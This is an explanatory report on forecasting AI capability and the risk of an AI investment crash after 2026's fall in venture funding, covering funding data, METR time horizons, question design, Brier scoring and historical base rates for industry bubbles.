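# Forecasting Generative AI After the Venture-Funding Boom: How Often Hype, Breakthrough Claims and Setbacks Last

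## What is being forecast, and where AI funding stands in December 2026

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code after training on very large collections of such material. The best-known examples are chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022, and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that build these systems spend heavily on chips, electricity and researchers. Much of their money has come from venture capital, which investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares.

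Venture investment in AI reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, then fell in both the second and third quarters. Anyone who relies on AI companies' promises now has reason to ask whether the systems will keep improving if money becomes scarcer. The forecasts cover capability, meaning what an AI system can do on a stated test, regardless of its price, sales or publicity.

### Some terms

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In an invented example, thirty technology companies each promise a product within a year and twelve deliver, so the base rate of delivery is 40%. That figure is a starting estimate for a thirty-first company's promise. But the choice of reference class matters as much as the counting. If eight of the thirty companies were AI laboratories and six of those delivered, the base rate for AI laboratories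 would be 75%, though the sample is so small that a ninth laboratory's failure would lower it to 67%.

To forecast from comparable cases is to take the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case at hand: this laboratory's engineers, its chips, its plan for the year. Most working forecasts mix the two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a good specimen in January 2026. She was predicting the time horizon of the best AI system at the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time, so a system with a five-hour horizon solves about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. (The system itself may finish in minutes. The hours measure how hard the task is.)

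The best horizon on METR's software tasks was then about five hours, and it had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Another year at that rate would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours, which is the outside view. Cotra then used the inside view to raise her median to 24 hours, because recent progress looked faster than the long-run trend. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already been measured at about 12 hours.

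Compute is the amount of computation used to develop, train or run AI systems, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Funding increases AI capability mainly by paying for the chips and electricity that provide compute, although better methods can achieve the same capability with less compute.

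### Prices, funding and capability

Talk of an "AI bubble" usually mixes up asset prices, funding and capability. An asset price is what investors will pay for a claim on a company, while funding is money the company receives and can spend. When one investor sells existing shares to another, the trade sets a price but the company receives nothing. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) describes these "secondary" sales as a staple of the private market, on pace to match their 2025 record.

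A fall in share prices does not reduce the cash a laboratory already has. It can make the next sale of new shares harder, but that may happen much later or never. Capability can also hold up when funding falls, since an existing system keeps working if its maker's next funding round fails. A forecaster who reads "AI is in trouble" should ask which of these quantities fell, and by how much. In this report, a crash is a fall in asset prices of at least 40% within two years. A funding downturn is a sustained fall in the money invested in a technology, whatever happens to share prices.

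### Venture funding in 2026

Commercial data firms count venture funding, and their totals differ. A Taiwanese news article, 方 (2026), *全球AI融資連兩季縮水 市場憂重演千禧年網路泡沫*, gives AI funding of $226 billion in the first quarter, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. It credits the figures to market data in the foreign press and names no provider. Figures from Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-ups, are slightly different. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* compiles them as $242 billion, about $143.5 billion and $102 billion. The site estimated the second-quarter figure by taking 70% of that quarter's $205 billion in total funding. Crunchbase reported that AI's share was more than 70%, so the true number is somewhat higher.

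Both series show that AI funding fell in the second quarter of 2026 but was still higher than in almost any earlier quarter. CB Insights (2026) shows the same pattern and ranks the quarter as the second-highest ever for AI funding.

| US$ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI venture funding, from 方 | 226.0 | 153.1 | 103.3 |
| AI venture funding, Crunchbase, from AIAIAI.FYI | 242 | about 143.5 | 102 |
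| The Crunchbase figures without OpenAI and Anthropic | about 90 | about 78.5 | about 102 |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, from AIAIAI.FYI | 147.4 (half-year average) | 147.4 (half-year average) | 201.9 |

Ten deals supplied most of the venture investment in the first quarter of 2026. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion worldwide, across all industries, up from $128.6 billion in the previous quarter. Ten rounds of more than $2 billion each made up over $206 billion of that. The rest came to less than $125 billion, slightly below the previous quarter's total. According to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), five US companies accounted for $188.6 billion, led by OpenAI with $122 billion, Anthropic with $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI with $20 billion. The previous record for a whole quarter, set in late 2021, was $210.8 billion.

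Lazarus (2026) reported similar concentration in Crunchbase data for February alone, when start-ups raised $189 billion and 83% of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the self-driving car company Waymo. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a joint report by a data firm and the venture industry's trade body, put US venture funding in the first quarter at $267.2 billion, more than in any full year on record except 2021 and 2025. Funding still grew at every stage, from the youngest companies to the oldest, according to a Crunchbase analysis reposted by CryptoRank (2026).

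The timing of two companies' fundraising explains the fall that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about $152 billion in the record first quarter. Anthropic raised another $65 billion on 28 May, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a Chinese survey of American venture money. In the third quarter, no company raised more than $5 billion in a single round. Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's rounds, Crunchbase's AI totals were about $90 billion in the first quarter, about $78.5 billion in the second and about $102 billion in the third.

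That subtraction combines figures from different sources, so it needs a check. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) gives the half-year total for all industries, and Huxiu puts the two laboratories' share at 43%, or about $219 billion. The laboratories' three rounds add up to $217 billion, which is consistent with that share.

Third-quarter funding was also more spread out. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports Crunchbase's total as $159 billion, down 25% from the second quarter, with AI companies taking 64%. A record 27 companies raised rounds of at least $1 billion, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second, but they accounted for only about a third of the quarter's total. The software company Databricks and the research laboratory Safe Superintelligence raised the most, at $5 billion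 each.

KPMG's third-quarter count was higher, at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Gaps of this size between providers are normal, so a forecast of "AI venture funding" has to name one provider and stick to it. The totals for the first nine months are closer together. Huxiu gives $679 billion, using Crunchbase's data, and Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698.3 billion, twice the figure for the same months of 2025. Funding fell in two quarters of 2026, but the year is still the largest in the industry's history.

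### Share prices and Anthropic's listing

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US share indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November 2026. That put prices back where they stood in April, so the November fall would amount to a crash only if the indexes had risen by two thirds between April and their peak. Chip companies' shares had fallen earlier. In mid-October, Financial News carried a report of an 11.6% slide in SOXX, a fund that holds chip makers' shares. Some of the trouble had nothing to do with the economics of AI. In early December, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, dropped before the market opened, after its chief executive admitted that smugglers had taken its chips into China.

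Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange that same day in November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX had set the previous record in June with about $75 billion.

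Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The closing price gives a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion. Headlines reported the 17% gain on the offer price, but someone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close.

The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its May funding round. Over the same six months, venture funding fell and the wider market slipped back to its April level. The record fundraising came on a day when the index fell. ABC News also mentions investors' fears of an AI bubble. The listing does not settle whether those fears are justified, but it shows that in late November public shareholders were still willing to give a frontier laboratory more money than any venture round had raised, except OpenAI's.

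### Who pays for AI now

Many venture investors in AI are corporations rather than specialist venture funds. In Huxiu's survey, corporate investors account for 87.9% of the value of US venture deals in AI. That figure probably counts the full value of every round a corporation joined, so it overstates what the corporations themselves invested. Even so, Nvidia alone put more than $40 billion into AI companies' shares in the first four months of 2026. Cloud providers tie their investments to long contracts for their own computing services.

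Part of this money therefore returns to the investors, as when a chip maker or cloud company invests in a laboratory that spends the money on that company's chips or computers. 方 quotes analysts at the index provider FTSE Russell who liken the arrangement to vendor financing, in which a supplier lends customers the money to buy its goods, and to the telecoms building boom of the late 1990s. Shares in Cisco, which sold equipment for that boom, later fell by 80% to 90%. 方 also notes that the companies behind today's spending are very profitable, whereas many internet companies of 2000 had hardly any revenue.

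Those profitable companies now spend the most. According to AIAIAI.FYI's tally of their quarterly and annual filings, the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. They spent $201.9 billion in the third quarter alone, up from an average of $147.4 billion in each of the first two quarters and $94 billion a quarter in 2025. The four companies now spend about twice as much in a quarter as all AI start-ups raise from venture investors.

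They pay for most of this with cash from their existing businesses, and there are signs of strain. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, turned negative in the third quarter. A company in that position has to draw on savings, borrow or build less.

Lenders have begun to hesitate, at least in one case. In early December, banks were struggling to sell on a $3.1 billion loan for AI chips that Nvidia had backed, a kind of debt that lenders had thought fairly safe. One stalled loan is weak evidence about the whole market. Interest rates matter more, because a rise makes every data centre built with borrowed money more expensive. Huxiu reports that the US central bank had just raised rates for the first time in 14 months and that the ten-year government bond yielded 5.27%.

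Public shareholders are the newest source of funding for frontier laboratories. Two Chinese laboratories, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong early in the year at valuations of more than $6 billion each. SpaceX, whose listing financed AI as well as rockets, announced a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026, second-quarter edition). The Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

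A fall in venture funding is therefore a poor measure of the money available for frontier research. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, equal to four fifths of what AI companies raised from venture investors in the third quarter, but venture totals exclude public offerings. As more laboratories go public, venture totals will fall further, even if the laboratories' budgets double. Laboratories also spend the money from a venture round over several years, so OpenAI still had money left from its $122 billion round when the next quarter's venture total came in lower.

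The count is also too broad, because much of the funding that data firms classify as AI goes to companies that do no frontier research, including data-centre builders and makers of business software.

By Crunchbase's figures, venture funding and capital spending together averaged about $340 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. They fell by about a tenth to about $304 billion in the third quarter, still about twice the 2025 average. The total counts some money twice, first when a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory and again when the laboratory's payments help to build the next data centre. Capital spending is also an imprecise measure of research, because company filings do not separate AI data centres from others, and a data centre used mainly to answer customers' questions adds little to the next model.

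### Where capability stands

AI capability has not fallen along with venture funding. The best single data series on capability is METR's. Its staff time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have each AI system attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t. The curve is usually p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon, the human time at which its chance of success is one half.

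In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a much slower long-run trend, with a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record, or a little under fourfold growth a year. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling about every 4.2 months, so the pace seems to have picked up recently, although METR changed its tasks along the way and the first and last figures are not strictly comparable.

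The change of tasks was overdue. By January the newest models could do all but a few tasks in the old set, so it could no longer rank the best models. The 12-hour estimate that undermined Cotra's forecast in March had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. November's estimate of 27 hours, made on the harder set, is close to her January median of 24.

Equal multiples on this scale are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was nearly linear. This weakens the early part of METR's chart more than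 the recent part, because the rise from one hour to 27 hours is above the flat range.

Progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They also improved on work that is harder to score, but from a lower level. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when success can be checked automatically and badly when nobody can tell for months whether an idea was good.

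The research group Epoch AI found a similar result when it gave six models real office tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's general index of capability. A prediction that "AI will keep improving" could therefore come true on METR's software tasks and fail on Epoch's office tasks in the same year.

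## Writing a question that can be scored

Nobody can score "Will AI progress last?" as written, because two people could watch the same events and honestly give opposite answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could tell you whether the answer was yes or no. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. The forecasting website Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend breaking it into narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

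The writer of a scorable question about AI has to choose which curve to follow, how to measure it, what level it must reach and by what date, and who judges the result.

### Choosing the curve

Many live questions about an "AI bubble" follow share prices. On Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, traders can bet on whether the bubble will burst by a given date. The rules, which also appear on Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, list six events, and the answer is yes if at least three occur:

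- Nvidia's shares fall 50% from their peak.
- SOXX, the chip-share fund, falls 40% from its peak.
- The shares of any one of five hardware suppliers fall 50% from their peak.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1 or less for five days.

A slump in chip shares could meet three of these conditions by itself, and none of the conditions covers venture funding or capability. The rules also leave unclear whether a supplier's shares count if they had already halved when the market opened.

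On 10 October 2026, traders put the chance of a burst by the end of the year at 6%. The news site 24/7 Wall St. took this to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December" (*Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). But Nvidia could fall 49% and SOXX 39% without triggering either condition, and few investors would say the trade had held after such losses.

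Remmelt and Marcus define a crash by company revenue in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt wins if at least two of three things happen by the end of 2026: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. He risks $5,000 to win $25,000, so he breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5/(5 + 25), or one in six. Remmelt puts the chance at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%. However, Remmelt thinks a crash would most plausibly come from a fall in investment, with subscription revenue mostly holding up, in which case he would lose the bet despite being right about the crash.

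The answer to a funding question depends heavily on the period over which funding is measured. *The prospect of an AI winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment and puts the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. AI venture funding fell by more than half between the first and third quarters of 2026, the industry's biggest year, so the same rule applied to quarterly venture funding would already have counted a winter.

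On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* stood at 39%. The answer is yes only if at least three major financial news outlets describe a sustained downturn as an "AI bubble burst" or something equivalent. A documented reduction in "AI venture funding and valuations" over two consecutive quarters counts as one such downturn. Funding has now fallen for that long, but Anthropic's valuation rose over the same months. Whoever settles the question will have to decide whether both must fall, and the result could still depend on the words editors choose.

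Metaculus has a more direct question on disclosed venture funding for AI start-ups worldwide in 2029. Only two people had answered it, and their estimate was above $950 billion, the top of the available range (Metaculus' *What will be the total VC funding for AI startups in 2029* (2025)). Because the scale stopped there, the estimate gives only a minimum.

### Measure and threshold

METR's time horizon is the obvious measure of capability, but a question has to specify which value counts. The 12-hour estimate that contradicted Cotra's forecast would pass a 10-hour threshold on its central value, but its interval reached well below 10 hours. The method matters too, since Fithian calculated different horizons from the same kind of data by fitting a different curve.

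The threshold defines what "last" means. Suppose the deadline is 31 December 2027, which is 406 days after Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would double 2.07 times and reach about 113 hours. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach about 350 hours. A horizon of 200 hours would therefore exceed the long-run trend and still be a marked slowdown from 2026. Because both descriptions would be accurate, the writer has to choose one before the result is in.

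Some measures, such as the best score any AI system has reached, cannot show a decline because they can only rise or stay level. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change over time. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that result stands as a minimum even if later sets prove harder. A reader also pointed out that the hard subset had 15 problems, so each one changes the score by nearly seven percentage points.

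Questions about data centres should distinguish announced plans from operating capacity. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, has a question closing on 18 December 2026 about the largest data centre planned in the US by the end of 2030. Its rules set out the procedure very well, naming the Epoch AI table, the column to read and the hour at which staff will read it. But *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) covers announced plans, and a company short of money could leave such a plan on its website for years. When the question opened, the largest planned site was Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 3,328 megawatts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about the capacity of very large data centres in operation worldwide, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

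### The date and the judge

Testers need time to measure a new model, so a question should set the deadline for the model's release before the deadline for its result. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, any model released by 31 August counted, and the market stayed open for another two months to allow time for METR's figures.

The test itself may also change before the deadline. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* counts new METR tasks if they are "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at the same horizon length. METR has since moved to harder tasks, and someone must now judge whether they are comparable. A trader on Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026* reported an informal poll of METR's staff with a looser condition, that METR would still be reporting something analogous to its current measure. On average, the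 staff gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32.

How a question resolves can depend as much on who decides as on what happened. In an example from outside AI, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show but did not audibly sing. The prediction market Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Its rival Kalshi, where people had traded more than $47.3 million on who would perform, interpreted its own terms more conservatively (the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*).

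Forecasters sometimes include this risk in their probabilities. FutureSearch's *AI capex pullback 2026* gives a 13% chance of a pullback in AI capital spending, and one of the two tail risks it lists is that a judge might read the clause on cancelled projects literally. Quoting the 13% as the chance of a real pullback therefore overstates the forecast.

With these choices made, a question about capability might read: "Will METR publish, by 31 March 2028, a central estimate of at least 110 hours for the 50% time horizon of a model that its developer released to the public by 31 December 2027?" Metaculus also advises writers to name a fall-back in case the source stops publishing. It is better to count the answer as yes if METR reports that a model is beyond the range of its tasks and that range extends past 110 hours. Cancelling the question if METR drops the measure would be simpler, but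 it would bias the results. METR might drop it because models had become too good for any task set it could afford, and the cancelled questions would then be the ones where progress was fastest.

### Four outcomes for a breakthrough claim

A breakthrough claim is a public announcement that an AI system can do something important that none could do before. Most such claims need a finer verdict than "true or false". For example, a laboratory might announce in January that its system interprets live speech in 40 languages as accurately as professional interpreters. A forecaster could then set a due date of 31 December and a final date one year after that, and write down in advance that reaching this accuracy in 20 languages would make the claim partly true.

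- Sustained gain: independent testers confirm all 40 languages by the due date, and later systems keep or improve the capability.
- Achieved late: testers confirm all 40, but only between the due date and the final date.
- Partly achieved: by the final date testers have confirmed at least 20 languages but fewer than 40.
- Reversal: the laboratory withdraws the claim, someone refutes it, or the system fails when independent testers try it.

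Some claims never get an independent test. The forecaster should leave them out of the success rate but publish how many there are, since a laboratory with a weak result has the most to lose from outside testing.

Suppose an invented set of ten claims contains four sustained gains, one gain achieved late, two partly achieved, one reversal and two claims not yet due. The success rate is 40% if only sustained gains count as successes and all ten claims are included. It rises to 88% if late and partial achievements also count and the two claims not yet due are excluded.

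| Rule | Successes | Claims counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sustained gains count; leave out claims not yet due | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Late achievements count too | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Half credit for late and partial achievements | 5.5 | 8 | 69% |
| Full credit for late and partial achievements | 7 | 8 | 88% |
| Only sustained gains count; claims not yet due count as failures | 4 | 10 | 40% |

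Claims not yet due can distort the rate if the forecaster records successes as soon as they happen. If one of the two comes true early, the strict rate rises from 4 out of 8 to 5 out of 9, but the other cannot count as a failure until its deadline passes. Successes therefore enter the record sooner than failures, which makes the success rate for recent claims too high. Counting each claim only after its deadline, even if it has already come true, avoids this bias.

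Published hit rates also depend on the scoring rules. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, gives itself a hit rate of 53% on 59 forecasts since 2018, or 66% with partial credit. Those percentages are consistent with 31 hits and 16 partial successes, if a partial success earns half a point. Counting the ten forecasts for 2026 that are still open as failures would cut the 53% hit rate to 45%.

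### Forecasts that depend on funding

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Metaculus calls the condition the parent question and the event being forecast the child question. Here the parent could be "Will Crunchbase's total for AI venture funding in 2027 be less than half its total for 2026?" The child should cover a later date, because laboratories spend the money from a funding round over several years. It could ask whether METR's time horizon will stay on its long-run trend through the end of 2028, which would bring it to about 410 hours.

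The forecaster then gives two probabilities, one for a world where funding halves and one for a world where it does not, because a single overall forecast hides the difference between them. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 25% chance that funding halves. Ana gives capability a 40% chance of keeping pace if funding halves and 60% if it does not, so her overall forecast is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 55%. Ben thinks venture money makes no difference and says 55% in both cases, so his overall forecast is the same as Ana's even though they disagree about the effect of funding.

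The two probabilities in a conditional pair need not add up to 100%. Both could be 90%, or both 10%. The worked example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) could mislead on this point because its two probabilities add up to 100% by coincidence. Forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if Bing did not.

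The 20-point gap between Ana's two answers also doesn't measure how much damage she thinks a funding cut would do. Funding might halve because progress had already slowed, or a rise in interest rates might hurt both. Metaculus accepts pairs in which a third factor drives both events, so its conditional forecasts can be good predictions even when neither event causes the other.

A conditional pair asks for one forecast if an event happens and another if it doesn't, and only one of the two is ever scored. In Metaculus' Conditional Cup, 28 forecasters estimated the chance that Nvidia's shares would drop below $250 before the end of 2024, both if an AI language model caused a cyberattack, virus or worm before 2025 and if none did. None did, so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" forecast and scored the other. Annulled forecasts can't be checked, so a forecaster needs many such pairs to build up a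 record on both sides.

### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a probability was from what happened. The formula in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), for a forecast of probability q, is:

score = (1 − q)² if the event happens, and q² if it does not.

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

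Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

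One result is weak evidence of skill, however. Suppose the true chance is 70% and a rival says 60%. The rival's expected score is 0.22, only 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster who says 70%, and the rival gets the better score whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. Telling the two apart by the usual two-standard-error rule would take about 340 independent questions of this kind. Questions about the AI boom are far from independent, since one bad quarter for chip shares could settle a dozen of them together.

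A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events she rates at 70% occur. If she gave 20 claims a 70% chance and only 8 held up, she was overconfident, and if 19 held up, she was too cautious.

A good forecaster is well calibrated and can also tell stronger claims from weaker ones. Suppose five of ten claims prove to be sustained gains. Someone who gave every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but those forecasts don't distinguish between the claims. Someone else gave 80% to five claims, of which four held up, and 20% to the other five, of which one did. She is just as well calibrated, and her average score is better, at 0.16.

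## Estimating the odds that the funding boom ends in a crash

Lists of famous bubbles are a poor guide to the odds of a crash because they include only booms that crashed. A forecaster also needs to count the booms that kept going. Researchers have found these either by following every industry whose shares rose fast or by checking which inventions on a long list set off a boom.

### Industries whose shares doubled

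*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) studied US industries from 1926 to 2014. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. The sample included industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years and had beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

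Forty industries had qualifying run-ups between 1928 and 2012, in which their stock prices at least doubled. Within the next two years, 21 of them (53%) crashed, falling at least 40% from a peak. An industry at an ordinary moment had a 14% chance of such a fall. Crashes were more likely still after larger gains, both in the US and in 107 similar run-ups in 31 other countries.

| Gain over two years | US industries that crashed | Sectors abroad that crashed |
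|---|---|---|
| Any (an ordinary period) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (of 51) |

If the risk is spread evenly, a 53% chance over two years is about 9% a quarter. That is compatible with the 6% chance that Polymarket traders gave in October 2026 to an AI burst in the last 12 weeks of the year, under rules that required three separate bad events.

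A forecaster applying the 53% to AI has to choose a portfolio, such as chip makers, and check that it passed both tests. The market test is harder to pass in this boom than in most earlier ones, because AI companies make up so much of the market that their gains also lift the benchmark. A portfolio that gained only 50% belongs in the 20% row. The data do not include private laboratories' valuations.

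The 40 episodes are also not all independent. The 21 crashes fall into about eight clusters, with four crashes in 1928–29 and five in 1999–2000. If all 40 episodes were independent, the standard error on the 53% crash rate would be about eight percentage points. If the clustering leaves the equivalent of 15 independent episodes, it is about 13 points. The overseas sample helps less than its size suggests because booms also coincided across countries, as commodity shares did in 2007.

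Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the following year and nothing over two years, roughly the same as the market. The two-year average was zero because the industries that crashed lost 42% while the others gained 46%. Health-care shares, which didn't crash, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

The crashes also tended to come late. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the industry qualified, having risen another 30%. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999, more than doubled again over the next 17 months, and then fell 68%. An investor who sold when it qualified would have missed that second doubling. In May 2026 Fortune reported that the bank Wells Fargo considered AI a "euphoric" bubble and advised investors to stay in until it burst. The historical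 averages do not contradict that advice, but they do not help investors decide when to sell. Average returns turned negative only after the largest gains. The 15 US industries that had risen 150% lost 13% on average over the next two years.

### What raised the odds

Some features were more common in the run-ups that crashed. Share prices had become more volatile over the previous year, more companies had issued new shares, and newer companies had led the gains. The gains had also accelerated, and the whole market was expensive relative to its past earnings. Trading volume did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from the rest, and neither did sales growth, which was high in nearly every run-up.

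Of the 13 industries with high share issuance, nine (69%) crashed, but so did 12 industries without it. Of the 20 industries with high volatility, 60% crashed. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven features on 40 cases, so a few would probably look useful by luck. When they applied a strict correction for this, only price acceleration remained significant in the US data, at the lenient 10% level.

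The record listings of SpaceX and Anthropic are a weaker warning than their size suggests. The study measures issuance by the share of companies in an industry that went public or increased their share count by at least 5% in a year, so the two listings count as only two companies. In March 1999, 48% of US software companies met that condition. Company age suggests a lower risk of a crash, since Nvidia and Microsoft have both been on the stock market for decades. A forecaster should calculate both measures for today's chip and software industries before moving far from 53%.

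### Inventions with and without bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 and looked for speculation around each. Radio set off a strong boom and bust, while the telephone and television had milder ones. Insulin, the laser and polyester had none, though insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children.

They explain the difference by four factors. The first is uncertainty about who will profit and how, which gives investors room for rival stories. In the early days of electric light, nobody knew whether companies would make money by selling bulbs or current, or how to charge for either. The second is the presence of "pure-play" firms, whose fortunes depend on the invention and whose shares people can buy. The third is a convincing narrative that aligns investors' beliefs, as when Charles Lindbergh's flight across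 the Atlantic was followed by 127 share offerings in aviation. The fourth is that novice investors are able to take part.

Their best example is the Brush lighting system in Cleveland and London. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed his company. Its shares hardly traded, and Cleveland had no bubble. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares they could not yet pay for. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the London Brush company lost £600,000 in market value in three days.

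Goldfarb and Kirsch then tested the finished framework on 30 more recent innovations, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. They say the four factors make a bubble more likely, and they discuss technologies that, according to their theory, should have had a bubble but did not.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call any steep rise and sharp fall in prices a "boom and bust episode". They reserve "bubble" for episodes in which investors were fooled, and they look for an influx of novices and identifiable narratives as signs of this. Those signs are also two of their four causes, so these causes are nearly part of the definition of a bubble. Anyone who uses the four factors to predict a crash should therefore test them against price falls alone.

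In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8 on the pair's scale of 0 to 8. Small investors' access is the factor that has changed most since 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private then, so a small investor could buy into a frontier laboratory only indirectly, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Since Anthropic's listing, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in one directly. The score does not convert into a probability, so it cannot serve as a base rate, but it is a reason to set an estimate above one.

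*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it helped other industries grow, as smartphones did for apps. AI would score high on all three counts.

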